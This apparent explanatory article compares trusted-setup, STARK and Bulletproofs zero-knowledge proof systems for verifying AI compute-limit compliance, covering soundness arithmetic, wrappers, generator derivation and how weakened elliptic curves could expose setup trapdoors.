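Baghery's faster method uses a single check to test that each power is τ times the one before. It multiplies the equation for each power by a random weight and checks only the sum of the weighted equations.

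In the earlier example with τ = 10 modulo 101, the correct powers are 10, 100 and 91. If somebody changes the 91 to 90 and the weights are 3 and 5, the left side is 3 × 100 + 5 × 90 = 750, which is 43 modulo 101. The right side is 10 × (3 × 10 + 5 × 100) = 5300, which is 48, so the check fails. A wrong list passes only if its errors happen to cancel, and with weights of up to 2⁸⁰ the chance of this is at most 1 in 2⁸⁰.

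Baghery describes the saving as substantial. In an earlier study of the same technique, Baghery and colleagues found that it made checks 110 to 150 times faster for PLONK and similar systems. The operator's check for PLONK needs only two pairings, however long the list is. The regulator's check needs about one more pairing for each update.

Their fastest results were for Basilisk, a relative of PLONK. On a desktop with 16 threads, they checked an SRS for 2 million multiplication gates in under a minute and updated it in about 11 minutes. PLONK should take about as long for 2 million gates of any kind, since it needs a list of the same length. The comparison with 55 minutes isn't exact, because the 2017 figure was for Groth16, which needs extra lists for α and β.

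If the final SRS fails the check, the parties can find the first faulty update by checking the middle version, then repeating the search in the half that contains the first error. Baghery and colleagues found the faulty update in less than four minutes for 1,000 updates and about a million gates. The organisers need to keep every intermediate version, because a contributor can publish a valid proof of its factor alongside a corrupted list, and they could not identify that contributor from the update proofs alone.

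## STARKs: hash functions in place of a ceremony

If an operator and a regulator can't agree on who should run a setup, they can use a STARK, as the June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues does. STARKs have no trapdoor because their parameters are only a few public choices: a prime, a hash function and the number of spot checks the verifier makes. But a STARK proof takes up hundreds of kilobytes instead of a few hundred bytes.

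### From a table to a proof

The operator first records the computation as a table. For the compliance proof, each row can cover one chip and hold its counter, the counter's binary digits and the running total. Without the digits, a fleet of four chips might give this table:

| Chip | Counter | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 |

The table's rules connect neighbouring rows. Here, each total must equal the total above it plus the counter beside it. The full fleet fills 10,000 rows, and the operator adds empty ones to reach 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Many current STARKs use primes of about 31 bits because processors handle them quickly, so the operator would have to spread a total near 10²⁵ over several columns.

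A verifier that checked a few random rows would probably miss one false total among 16,384. The operator therefore turns each column into a polynomial, as in PLONK, and evaluates it at 131,072 points, eight times the number of rows. Two different polynomials of degree below 16,384 agree at no more than 16,383 points, so changing one entry in the table changes at least seven-eighths of the values in its column's list. This encoding is a Reed-Solomon code, and the ratio of rows to points, here 1/8, is its rate.

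The operator commits to the values with a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two below it, up to a single hash called the root. To reveal a value later, the operator sends it with the 17 hashes (544 bytes) that connect it to the root.

As in PLONK, the rules hold in every row exactly when one polynomial is a multiple of another, so the operator also commits to the values of the quotient. The verifier must also be sure that the committed lists are values of low-degree polynomials. In KZG the SRS ensures this, because it contains powers of τ only up to a fixed limit. A Merkle tree can hold any list of numbers, so a STARK needs a separate test for low degree.

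The usual test is FRI, which halves the number of coefficients in a polynomial each round. For example, f(X) = 5 + 3X + 2X² + X³ splits into its even powers, 5 + 2Y, and its odd powers, X(3 + Y), where Y = X². The verifier picks a random number β, say 2, and the operator replaces f with (5 + 2Y) + 2(3 + Y) = 11 + 4Y, which has two coefficients instead of four.

The verifier can check this fold at X = 2 with two values, f(2) = 27 and f(−2) = −1. The even part is half their sum, which is 13, and the odd part is half their difference divided by X, which is 14 / 2 = 7. The folded polynomial should therefore equal 13 + 2 × 7 = 27 at Y = 4, and 11 + 4 × 4 is 27.

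In the running example, the operator first uses random weights to merge all its lists into one, then folds the result 14 times. This reduces the polynomial to a constant and the 131,072 values to eight equal values. The operator publishes a root for each round, and the verifier follows some random positions, called queries, through all the folds.

The operator derives each challenge (β and the positions) by hashing the public inputs and everything it has committed to so far, a method known as the Fiat-Shamir transform. This lets a court check the proof later, which it could not do if a verifier had chosen the challenges live. If the operator changed the limit afterwards, every challenge would change too. The documentation project eth-act describes an interactive proof, a polynomial commitment and Fiat-Shamir as layers of every proof system it compares.

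Because the positions to be checked come from a hash, a cheating operator can test a false proof in private. If the positions would expose the fraud, it can change a random number in the proof to get new ones, and repeat this until they miss the fraud. The verifier sees only the last attempt. Cryptographers therefore measure soundness in bits, where 100 bits means that a cheat should expect to need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

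### The soundness arithmetic

A cheating prover's values don't all lie on a single low-degree polynomial, but some of them can. The prover computes the folds from that polynomial instead of from its actual values, so a query detects the cheating only at a point where the values and the polynomial differ.

Some polynomial of degree below 16,384 fits any 16,384 values, so a cheating prover can always arrange agreement at an eighth of the points. Each query then misses the fraud with probability 1/8, or 2⁻³, so it adds at most 3 bits of security. The proven guarantee is only 1.5 bits per query because it stops at the Johnson bound, where the fraction of points in agreement is the square root of the rate, here √(1/8) ≈ 0.354, or 2⁻¹·⁵. A simpler proven analysis, called unique decoding, gives even less.

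| Analysis at rate 1/8 | Chance that a query misses | Bits per query | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding (proved) | 9/16 | 0.83 | 155 |
| Johnson bound (proved) | 0.354 | 1.5 | 86 |
| Older conjecture (now disproved) | 1/8 | 3 | 43 |

Designers often use grinding to reduce the number of queries. Before learning the positions, the operator has to find a number whose hash begins with, say, 20 zero bits, which takes about a million tries. An honest operator does this once, but a cheating operator must repeat it for every attempt, so grinding adds 20 bits of security. At 1.5 bits per query, 72 queries would then be enough for 128 bits.

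A proof is only as secure as its weakest step, which may not be the queries. Cantina, a platform for security reviews, published a calculation for OpenVM, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. At rate 1/16 under unique decoding, 88 queries gave 80.3 bits of security and grinding added 20, bringing them to 100.3. The step that merges the columns reached only 99.5 bits, including 12 from its own grinding.

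These margins matter more in compliance than in most uses because the operator has so much computing power. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that can each compute 10 billion hashes per second. If the designers had trusted the conjecture and chosen 43 queries, the Johnson bound would guarantee only 64.5 bits of security, and the fleet could make 2^64.5 attempts in three days. An attack that succeeds with so few attempts may not exist, but no proof rules it out. The fleet would need about 380 years to make 2^80 attempts and 400 million years to make 2^100.

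Specialised machines are much faster. Bitcoin's miners together computed about 10²¹ hashes per second in 2025. At that rate, 2⁸⁰ hashes take about 20 minutes, so 80 bits of security is too few against a state.

### What happened to the conjecture

FRI repeatedly merges two lists, f and g, into f + βg. This is safe only if the merged list is rarely closer to a low-degree polynomial than f and g are. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) studies this property, called a proximity gap. If f + zg is close to a low-degree polynomial for enough values of z, then f and g should each be close to one too, and should match those polynomials at the same points.

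Mathematicians had proved this up to the Johnson bound and conjectured that it held almost to capacity, where only an eighth of the points agree. Designers who counted 3 bits per query relied on the conjecture. Crites and Stewart (November 2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved this conjecture and related ones behind two other tests, DEEP-FRI and WHIR.

*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) followed in April with a simple counterexample for codes over multiplicative subgroups of prime fields, the kind of evaluation points that folding requires. The counterexample consists of lists f and g that are not both close to the code, although many of their combinations are. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) gives a full proof based on a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin.

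The failure occurs at a distance on the order of 1/log n from capacity, where n is the number of points. For 131,072 points, log₂ n is 17. If the unknown constant were 1, designers would have to allow for a cheat that agrees at about 18 percent of the points. Each query would then provide at most 2.4 bits of security, and 43 queries would provide about 105 bits instead of 128.

A counterexample of this kind isn't a forged proof, and the results don't contradict the Johnson bound. The question is still open between that bound and the region of failure. According to *Locality of Curve-Decoding and Improved Proximity Gaps* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation, which funds research for the Ethereum blockchain, has offered $1 million in prizes for settling it.

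Designers may also regain some efficiency by changing the code or the way lists are merged. The same paper reports that Guruswami and Goyal proved gaps nearly up to capacity for several related codes, though existing systems would have to switch to those codes to benefit. Separately, the proven error in merging lists grows with their length, which lowers the proven security by log₂ n bits, or 17 in the running example. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) avoids this loss by merging the lists differently.

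An operator that reports once a quarter doesn't need to wait for any of this. It can make 86 queries instead of 43 and send a proof about twice as large.

### Where deployed systems stand

Ethereum's developers are the most demanding users of STARKs. They want the computers that run the network to check a short proof of each block instead of repeating its transactions, and a forged proof could create money from nothing. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked for proofs under 300 KiB (about 307,000 bytes) with 128 bits of security, though 100 bits would be acceptable at first.

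After the conjecture was disproved, the Foundation insisted on security that doesn't depend on unproven mathematics. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) warned that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80. It asked development teams to reach 100 provable bits with proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of 2026. *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the 128-bit deadline to early December and asked for a written security argument covering the whole system.

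Published figures for individual systems are lower than 128 bits. Starknet, a network that relies on STARKs, lists 96 bits for RISC Zero and for its own S-two prover, and 100 for SP1, OpenVM and the older Stone prover. These numbers aren't directly comparable. RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* bases its 96 bits on the Toy Problem conjecture, which is that the best attack on a simplified version of the protocol is also the best attack on the real one. Cantina's figure of 99.5 bits for OpenVM doesn't depend on such a conjecture.

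A security level in bits can therefore mislead a regulator that doesn't know which analysis produced it. A system with rate 1/2, 84 queries and 16 bits of grinding has 100 bits under the old conjecture, but only 58 at the Johnson bound, because each query adds half a bit instead of 1. The fleet described above could make 2⁵⁸ attempts in 48 minutes. The Ethereum Foundation's calculator, *soundcalc*, lets outsiders repeat this arithmetic for many systems.

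### Trusting the hash function and the code

An operator that could find two inputs with the same hash could change its table after committing to it, so the fastest hash function isn't necessarily the best choice. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256 for Ethereum's move to hash-based cryptography. BLAKE3 is faster to prove, but cryptanalysts have studied it less and it has only seven rounds of mixing. The researchers wanted a security margin wide enough that breaking the hash would require entirely new techniques.

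Two states that distrusted each other's preferred hash function could build the tree with both. A cheater would then have to find one pair of inputs that collided under both functions. Each entry in the tree would be twice as long.

The code is probably the weaker point. FRI ends with a polynomial that should have very low degree, and the verifier has to check that it does. L2BEAT, a site that reviews blockchain systems, reports that a flaw in this check in the Plonky3 software library affected SP1 until a fix in June 2025. A separate FRI flaw in the same library had required a fix in March.

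Most of these systems are zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove the execution of any program written for a simple processor. Their tables have to describe every instruction, which leaves many places where a mistake could go unnoticed. In 2026, zkSecurity ran the same programs on several zkVMs and looked for differences in behavior. It found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. These bugs stopped valid programs from being proved or produced wrong results before proving, but none was a new way to forge a proof.

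Formal verification helps with the parts of a system it covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that formal verification had established strong security properties for certain parts of SP1 Hypercube, but the system still had a bug. A compliance operator could avoid most of this complexity with a table designed only to add counters. The regulator would then have to review new software, but much less of it.

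### Size and speed

With the two-way folding described above, each query in the running example needs about 150 hashes, or just under 5 kilobytes, so 86 queries need about 400 kilobytes. Designers reduce the total by folding eight or sixteen ways instead of two and by sending shared hashes only once. To check the proof, a regulator has to compute about 13,000 hashes, which takes a laptop well under a second.

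WHIR, one of FRI's successors, makes proofs smaller by using fewer queries in later rounds. FRI shrinks the polynomial and the list of points by the same factor, so the rate stays at 1/8. WHIR shrinks the list more slowly. If each round divides the number of coefficients by 16 but only halves the list, the rate falls to 1/64 and then 1/512. At the Johnson bound, each query adds 1.5 bits of security in the first round, 3 in the second and 4.5 in the third, so reaching 128 bits takes 86 queries, then 43, then 29. The WHIR paper reports verification times of a few hundred microseconds.

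WHIR is already used in leanVM, the system Ethereum's researchers are building to combine many signatures into one proof, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (2026) reports that leanVM can process over 1,000 hash-based signatures per second and that its developers have formally verified it end to end.

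At that speed, checking signatures from all 10,000 chips inside the proof would take about 10 seconds, provided the chips signed with the same scheme. If the chips signed hash commitments instead, the proof would only have to recompute 10,000 hashes. Danga reports that leanVM handles more than 500,000 Keccak operations per second, so this would take about 0.02 seconds.

Proving general programs has also become fast, even for jobs much larger than adding 10,000 counters. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a test in which OpenVM proved blocks on an Ethereum test network in six to seven seconds, using eight consumer graphics cards for each of two versions of the block-processing software.

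### Wrappers that bring back a ceremony

Verifying a proof on a blockchain is expensive, and a STARK of several hundred kilobytes is often too large. Many systems therefore add a final step called a wrapper. The operator makes a Groth16 or PLONK proof that it has a valid STARK proof, and publishes only this short proof.

Anyone with the wrapper's trapdoor can forge the short proof without a STARK proof, however many bits of soundness the STARK has.

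RISC Zero ran its own ceremony to generate its Groth16 parameters. Its *Trusted Setup Security* describes the ceremony and explains how outsiders can check the result. RISC Zero published instructions for anyone who wanted to contribute, and contributor number 85 posted an attestation in April 2024 (feux07, *Attestation for RISC Zero STARK-to-SNARK Prover MPC Phase 2 Trusted Setup ceremony*, 2024). L2BEAT notes that the wrapper takes the version of the inner proof system as a public input, so RISC Zero can upgrade that system without a new ceremony. However, this also means that one leaked trapdoor would allow forged proofs for every version and every program.

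SP1 proofs can be wrapped in PLONK or Groth16. Succinct, which develops SP1, uses the Aztec Ignition SRS for PLONK. For Groth16, it ran its own setup among "several contributors", and L2BEAT describes Phase 2 of that setup as internal. A regulator that accepted SP1's Groth16 proofs would have to trust at least one person in this small group, so the PLONK wrapper has the better-documented setup.

The same STARK can have several wrappers, each with its own trapdoor. The developers of Citrea, a network built on Bitcoin, held a separate ceremony to wrap RISC Zero's proofs in a form that Bitcoin can check, as Citrea's *Trusted Setup Verification* describes. According to ProveKit's *Security and trust model*, its WHIR-based prover needs no setup unless the user turns on the optional Groth16 wrapper, and keys generated during development aren't good enough for real use.

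Wrappers also reintroduce a dependence on elliptic curves. RISC Zero and SP1 both use a curve called BN254 for wrapping, which unwrapped STARKs don't use. According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, the Ethereum Foundation warned on 6 December 2026 that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure".

A regulator that receives four files a year does not need a wrapper. It should require the operator to submit the STARK itself, and its software should reject anything else. The Ethereum Foundation's July 2025 requirements similarly rule out wrappers that use trusted setups.

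### STARKs that do not hide the data

Many systems described as zero-knowledge produce short proofs of correct computation but don't guarantee that the inputs stay secret. Ethereum's transactions are public, so a proof of a block doesn't need to keep them secret, and the security targets above don't cover secrecy.

Each query reveals values from every column. Designers choose evaluation points outside the original rows, so these values aren't entries in the table, but they still depend on the entries. Suppose all 10,000 chips worked in lockstep on one training run and ended with the same counter c. The column's polynomial would then be c times a polynomial that anyone can compute, and a single opened value would reveal c. Even when the counters differ, the verifier can use the opened values to test a guess about how the operator used its fleet.

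The operator can prevent this by adding more random values to each column than the verifier will open. The verifier makes 86 queries and opens two values per column for each query, so each column needs a little over 172 random values. The table has 6,384 spare rows, so these fit without making it larger, as long as the rules don't apply to those rows. The operator must also add a random polynomial before the first fold and mix a random number into each leaf of the Merkle tree, so that nobody can test guesses against the hashes.

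Users can't assume that a system does this correctly. According to RISC Zero documentation hosted on Mintlify, the company has not published a mathematical proof that its system is zero-knowledge. Proofs for separate segments of a program also reveal how long the program ran, though the combined proof does not. Running time would matter little for the compliance program if it performed the same steps whatever the counters were. The missing mathematical proof is a bigger concern for an operator that fears a hostile state will study every report it submits.

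A Groth16 wrapper would also hide the data, because the STARK would stay on the operator's premises and only the zero-knowledge wrapper would leave. An operator may therefore have an honest reason to ask for a wrapper, though the regulator has good reason to refuse. Adding the random values to the STARK itself serves both sides because it hides the data without a wrapper. The operator should have its own experts check the code that adds these values, since a mistake there would harm only the operator and the regulator's tests would not reveal it.

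## Bulletproofs: public generators with no hidden relation

Bulletproofs also work without a ceremony, and their proofs are about a kilobyte long, several hundred times shorter than a STARK proof. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) designed them in *Bulletproofs* mainly for cryptocurrencies that hide payment amounts but still need everyone to check that the amounts add up. A compliance proof has almost the same task. However, checking takes longer as the statement grows, and the public parameters can contain a trapdoor if someone chooses them badly.

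### Adding counters without seeing them

In the Pedersen commitment introduced earlier, C = vG + rH, the random number r hides the value v. The public points G and H are called generators. Adding the commitments to v₁ and v₂ gives a commitment to v₁ + v₂ with random number r₁ + r₂.

Adding commitments replaces much of the computation in the compliance circuit. Each of the 10,000 chips commits to its counter, signs the commitment, and passes the counter and the commitment's random number to the operator. The verifier checks the signatures and adds the commitments to get a commitment C to the fleet's total. If the limit is L, the point LG − C is a commitment to the limit minus the total. The operator then only has to prove that this difference isn't negative. It does so with a range proof, which shows that a committed number fits into a fixed number of binary digits.

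*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) builds this for financial orders. One software agent proves to another that an order is within a client's limit without disclosing the amount. A second range proof shows that the amount isn't negative.

The range proof applies directly to the point that the verifier computed, so the operator can't prove something about one total and report another. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) describes how a participant could cheat when the proof and the hidden value are separate objects, by encrypting 100,000 and attaching a valid proof that 34 lies between 0 and 255.

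### What someone who knows h can do

A Pedersen commitment is binding only if nobody knows the number h for which H = hG.

Suppose h = 10 and the arithmetic is modulo 101. One chip commits to 40 with r = 1, and another commits to 50 with r = 3. Their points encode 40 + 1 × 10 = 50 and 50 + 3 × 10 = 80, which add up to 130, or 29 modulo 101. This sum commits to the true total, v = 90, with r = 4. But 50 + 8 × 10 is also 130, so an operator who knows h can open the same commitment with v = 50 and r = 8, and report a compute total of 50 instead of 90.

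If the limit is 60, the true gap is −30, and an operator who doesn't know h can't make a range proof for it. An operator who knows h can make an ordinary range proof for a gap of 10 instead. To lower the total by d, the operator adds d/h to r.

The chips in this example counted correctly and signed correct commitments, so accurate metering doesn't prevent the fraud. The spot check of 100 random chips described earlier doesn't prevent it either, because the operator can open each of their commitments falsely too. The inspector would need the true opening from the chip itself. Comparing it with the operator's false opening would expose the fraud, since (90 − 50)/(8 − 4) gives h = 10. Anyone who finds two different openings of a commitment can compute the discrete logarithm of H in the same way, so finding them is as hard as computing that logarithm.

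A commitment to a list uses one generator per entry, and a prover who knows a relation between any two of the generators can cheat. If G₂ = 10G₁, the counters 13 and 4 give the same point as 3 and 5, because 13 + 40 = 3 + 50. The prover could then commit to counters that total 17 and later claim that they total 8.

In June 2026, zkSecurity reviewed a version of Bulletproofs that the cryptocurrency Monero plans to use, and wrote a new soundness proof for it. The proof shows how to take any prover that reliably convinces the verifier and extract either valid private values or a relation among the generators. Soundness therefore depends on nobody knowing such a relation.

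### Deriving generators from a public string

A verifier can't tell by looking at H whether someone knows h, but it can check where H came from. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) gives a method for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, whose equation is y² = x³ + 7 modulo a large prime:

1. Hash a public string together with a counter that starts at 0, and call the result x.
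2. Compute x³ + 7 and test whether it is a square modulo the prime.
3. If it is, take a square root as y and use the point (x, y).
4. If it isn't, add 1 to the counter and start again.

Suppose the prime is 101 and the hash gives x = 3 on the first attempt and x = 4 on the second. The first attempt fails because 3³ + 7 = 34 isn't a square modulo 101. The second gives 4³ + 7 = 71, and 24² = 576, which is 71 modulo 101, so the generator is (4, 24). About half of all x values give a square.

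Nobody obtained this point by multiplying G by a number, so anyone who wants h has to compute a discrete logarithm. An operator that proposes the string doesn't benefit from trying a billion of them first, because it doesn't know h for any of the resulting points. It would be insecure to hash the string to a number k and publish kG as H. That H would look just as random, but h would equal k, which anyone can compute by running the hash.

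*Hashing to Elliptic Curves* (Faz-Hernandez, Scott and colleagues, 2023) specifies methods for many curves, so a regulator doesn't need to invent one. In the Rust library *bulletproofs 5.0.0* (docs.rs), G is the standard base point of its curve group, and H comes from hashing G's bytes with SHA3-512. For the longer lists of generators, a second hash function expands the word "GeneratorsChain" and a short label into 64 bytes for each point. Code for Monero on docs.rs derives that currency's H by hashing its base point with Keccak-256.

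A verifier can reproduce the generators by writing its own program from the published description, then compare every point with the ones in its proof-checking software. This setup requires no participants and creates no secrets that must be destroyed, and a court can repeat the comparison years later. A treaty could include the string and the method in its text.

Bulletproofs can be described as having "no trusted setup" only if the derivation of their generators is public and somebody has checked it. If the software just lists H as a constant, the operator could have chosen it to be, for instance, 10G. In Swiss Post's electronic voting system, for example, outsiders couldn't verify how the generators had been derived.

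### How halving keeps proofs short

A gap of 10 has the binary digits 0, 1, 0, 1, starting with the lowest. The operator subtracts 1 from each digit to make a second list, −1, 0, −1, 0. Multiplying the lists position by position gives only zeros, which happens only if every digit is 0 or 1. Multiplying the digits by 1, 2, 4 and 8 and adding the results gives 10, a sum called an inner product. Random weights combine all these conditions into a claim about a single inner product, and the operator adds random numbers to the two lists so that they don't reveal the digits.

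Sending the lists would make the proof as long as the statement. The inner-product argument avoids this by repeatedly folding them in half.

The four counters from the STARK example are 3, 5, 4 and 2, and their inner product with 1, 1, 1, 1 is their total, 14. The operator commits to both lists and the total, then computes two cross terms. The inner product of the first list's left half and the second list's right half is 3 + 5 = 8, and the inner product of the first list's right half and the second list's left half is 4 + 2 = 6. The operator sends two points that commit to these cross terms, and a hash then produces a random challenge x, say 2.

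The first list becomes its left half plus x times its right half, which is (11, 9). The second becomes x times its left half plus its right half, which is (3, 3). Their inner product should be

8 + 14x + 6x² = 8 + 28 + 24 = 60

and 11 × 3 + 9 × 3 is indeed 60. Another round with x = 3 leaves only the numbers 38 and 12, which the operator sends. Their product is 456, as the same formula predicts from 60 and the new cross terms, 33 and 27.

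If the operator had claimed a total of 13, it would have had to choose cross terms that hid the error before it knew x. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of x, out of about 10⁷⁷. (Bünz and colleagues fold with x and 1/x. The version here avoids division, an improvement that zkSecurity also proposed in its review.)

Each additional round adds two points, or 64 bytes, to the proof and doubles the length of the lists it can handle. A range proof for 64 bits is therefore 672 bytes, and one for 128 bits is 736. Bünz and colleagues reduced the number of elements per round from six in an earlier argument to two.

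The verifier gets no such saving. It has to work out what the generators become after all the folds, and every original generator contributes to the result. Doubling the number of digits therefore roughly doubles the checking time.

The hash that produces the challenges has to cover the statement, including the commitment and the range. The original paper's description left this out. The security firm Trail of Bits reported the mistake, and Bünz and colleagues corrected it in April 2022. Without this step, a cheating prover could complete the rest of the proof first and then solve the verifier's equation for a commitment that fits. An operator would have less freedom to do this if the chips had already signed their commitments, but a regulator should still check that its software hashes all the public inputs.

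### Measured sizes and times

| Statement | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to check | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number has at most 64 digits | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms | Gopalakrishna |
| Sixteen such numbers | 928 bytes | 173 ms | 13.7 ms | Gopalakrishna |
| 512 such numbers | 1,253 bytes | 12.2 s | 0.76 s | Bünz and colleagues |
| A SHA-256 hash, 25,400 multiplications | 1,376 bytes | 19.5 s | 0.75 s | Bünz and colleagues |

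Gopalakrishna used one virtual processor in 2026, and Bünz and colleagues used one thread of an older laptop chip. According to docs.rs, the Rust library on a faster desktop processor creates a 64-bit range proof in 7.3 milliseconds and verifies it in about 1 millisecond.

Ramanan and colleagues built the same data-collection protocol with three proof systems. Each participant's message, which includes an encrypted value and a signature, was 924 bytes with Bulletproofs and 18,803 with a STARK, although the two versions don't prove exactly the same statement.

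The Rust library's range proofs support at most 64 bits, but the gap in the running example needs 84. If the chips counted operations in millions, the compute limit would be 10¹⁹, which fits in 64 bits. The range proofs for the total and the gap would then take up 736 bytes together, and the verifier could check them in about 3 milliseconds.

The proof would be a tiny part of what the operator submits, because the verifier also needs 10,000 commitments and signatures. These come to about a megabyte, which is more than a whole STARK proof. Bünz and colleagues found the same imbalance for a cryptocurrency exchange proving that it can repay its 2 million customers. Bulletproofs would shrink the exchange's range proofs from over 13 gigabytes to under 2 kilobytes, but the customers' commitments would still take 62 megabytes.

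This design assumes that the chips commit only to genuine counts. If the verifier worried that a faulty chip might commit to a negative number, the operator could add a range proof for every counter. At Gopalakrishna's speeds, one combined proof would take about three minutes to make and 14 seconds to check, and would still be under 2 kilobytes. That is slow compared with Groth16 but fast enough for a quarterly report.

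### Where Bulletproofs become too slow

Moving the signature checks inside the proof would add about 15 billion constraints for 10,000 chips. A circuit that checks one signature in ECDSA, a common signature scheme, has about 1.5 million constraints, according to *Efficient ECDSA signature verification using Circom*. At the speed Bünz and colleagues measured for SHA-256, a single thread would need over four months to make the proof, longer than the quarter it covers, and about five days to check it. The generators alone would fill about a terabyte.

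More processors or better circuits would make the proof faster to check. Monero's developers plan to use a more efficient way to prove curve arithmetic, which zkSecurity's *Notes and Proofs for Divisor Techniques* analyses. But even with a circuit a tenth of the size, checking the proof would take half a day on one thread. The verifier can check all 10,000 signatures outside the proof in about a second, so the main reason to put them inside it would be to hide the number of chips or which ones took part.

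The software is also less mature for general circuits than for range proofs. The Rust library's circuit interface is intended only for experiments and is disabled in the published version. An operator that needed more than sums and limits would have to use other code, such as the Monero library that zkSecurity reviewed.

### Halo 2

Halo 2, which Zcash used for the faulty Orchard circuit, descends from Bulletproofs. According to Zcash's documentation, Halo 2 represents circuits in an extended form of PLONK's format. It commits to polynomials with public generators instead of KZG, and opens the commitments with a halving argument. The Electric Coin Company's *The Pasta Curves for Halo 2 and Beyond* introduces Pallas and Vesta, the two curves its engineers designed for the system.

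A regulator can't tell from the name Halo 2 alone whether a system needs a ceremony. Some versions of the software, including the one Ramanan and colleagues chose, instead use KZG commitments, which depend on a powers-of-tau setup. Gopalakrishna lists another Halo 2 project as transparent. Knowing the curve helps, because KZG needs pairings. Ramanan and colleagues used BN254, which supports them, whereas Pallas and Vesta have no practical pairing. If an operator offers a Halo 2 proof on BN254, the regulator should ask whether it uses KZG and, if so, request the ceremony transcript.

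## How weaker elliptic curves would expose a finished setup

A ceremony destroys every copy of the trapdoor, but the published parameters still determine it. A KZG setup publishes the points P and τP, which together determine τ modulo the group's size. Bulletproofs have no trapdoor to destroy, but their public points G and H still determine a number h such that H = hG, even if H came from hashing a public string and nobody has ever known h. These systems are therefore safe only as long as computing discrete logarithms is infeasible. In late 2026, AI companies and governments gave people reason to doubt that it still is.

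### Recovering the trapdoor

In the earlier ceremony example, three participants drew 7, 23 and 58, and δ was 46 modulo 101. An attacker who has none of these numbers can still recover δ from P and δP. The attacker lists the points from 0P to 10P, then repeatedly subtracts 11P from δP until the result is on the list. This gives 46P, 35P, 24P, 13P and 2P, although the attacker recognises only the last one. Reaching 2P takes four subtractions, so δ = 4 × 11 + 2 = 46.

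This search needs at most about 20 points, or twice the square root of 101. On a curve with about 2²⁵⁴ points, similar methods need about 2¹²⁷ steps.

| System | Published points | Number recovered | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | P and τP | τ | Forged proofs for every circuit that uses the setup |
| Groth16, Phase 1 | P and τP | τ | Forged proofs for every circuit built on that phase |
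| Groth16, Phase 2, with γ = 1 | P and δP | δ | Forged proofs for one circuit |
| Bulletproofs | G and H | h | False openings of commitments |
| STARK, hashes only | None | None | Nothing |

Honest participants don't protect against this attack, because the attacker computes the combined result of everyone's numbers directly. After doing this once, the attacker can forge any number of proofs.

A regulator could update a KZG setup every quarter, which would force the attacker to find a new τ each time. This would help only if finding τ took longer than a quarter. It might take less time if the attacker could compute a large table once and reuse it. int08h (2026) raised that possibility for the weakness discussed below in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*.

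### Security levels of the pairing curves

The two pairing curves in the setups described earlier, BN254 and BLS12-381, have groups of almost the same size. The 381 in BLS12-381 refers to the length of a point's coordinates. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the size of the curve's group is a 255-bit number.

Pairings give the attacker a second way to find τ. Pairing τP with Q gives the same result as pairing P with Q and raising the result to the power τ. The attacker can therefore search for τ in a finite field, where there are faster methods than on the curve. Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu improved those methods in 2016. Later estimates put BN254 at about 100 bits of security, although its designers intended 128, and BLS12-381 at about 117 to 126.

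Publishing many powers of τ also reduces the computation needed to attack the curve, as Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the published list includes τ¹⁰P. Only ten nonzero numbers are tenth powers modulo 101, so the attacker tries those ten until one matches τ¹⁰P. Ten values of τ share that tenth power, and the attacker tries each against τP. This takes at most 20 tries instead of 100.

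Using the square-root shortcut at each stage reduces the attack on a real curve from about √r steps to about √(r/d) + √d. Here r is the size of the group, and d is the exponent of a published power, chosen so that it divides r − 1. Any curve that suits PLONK has suitable values of d, because PLONK needs n numbers whose n-th power is 1, and these exist only if n divides r − 1. A list of 2²⁸ powers therefore lowers security by about 14 bits.

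| Setup | Curve | Attack on the curve | With Cheon's method | Attack through the finite field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 32,768 powers | BLS12-381 | 127 bits | About 120 | About 117 to 126 |
| Aztec Ignition, 100 million powers | BN254 | 127 bits | About 113 | About 100 |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau, snarkjs file | BN254 | 127 bits | About 113 | About 100 |

Cheon's method makes no practical difference on BN254, because an attack through the finite field already takes less computation. None of these figures reflects the discoveries of late 2026.

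Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake roughly estimated that 100 bits of security would still be beyond a state's ability to break, 80 bits could be within its reach, and a large cluster of graphics processors could break about 60 bits (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*, 2026).

### Published algorithms

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, with a computer-checked version. The hypothesis stated that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a standard puzzle in which the solver has to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy a list of conditions.

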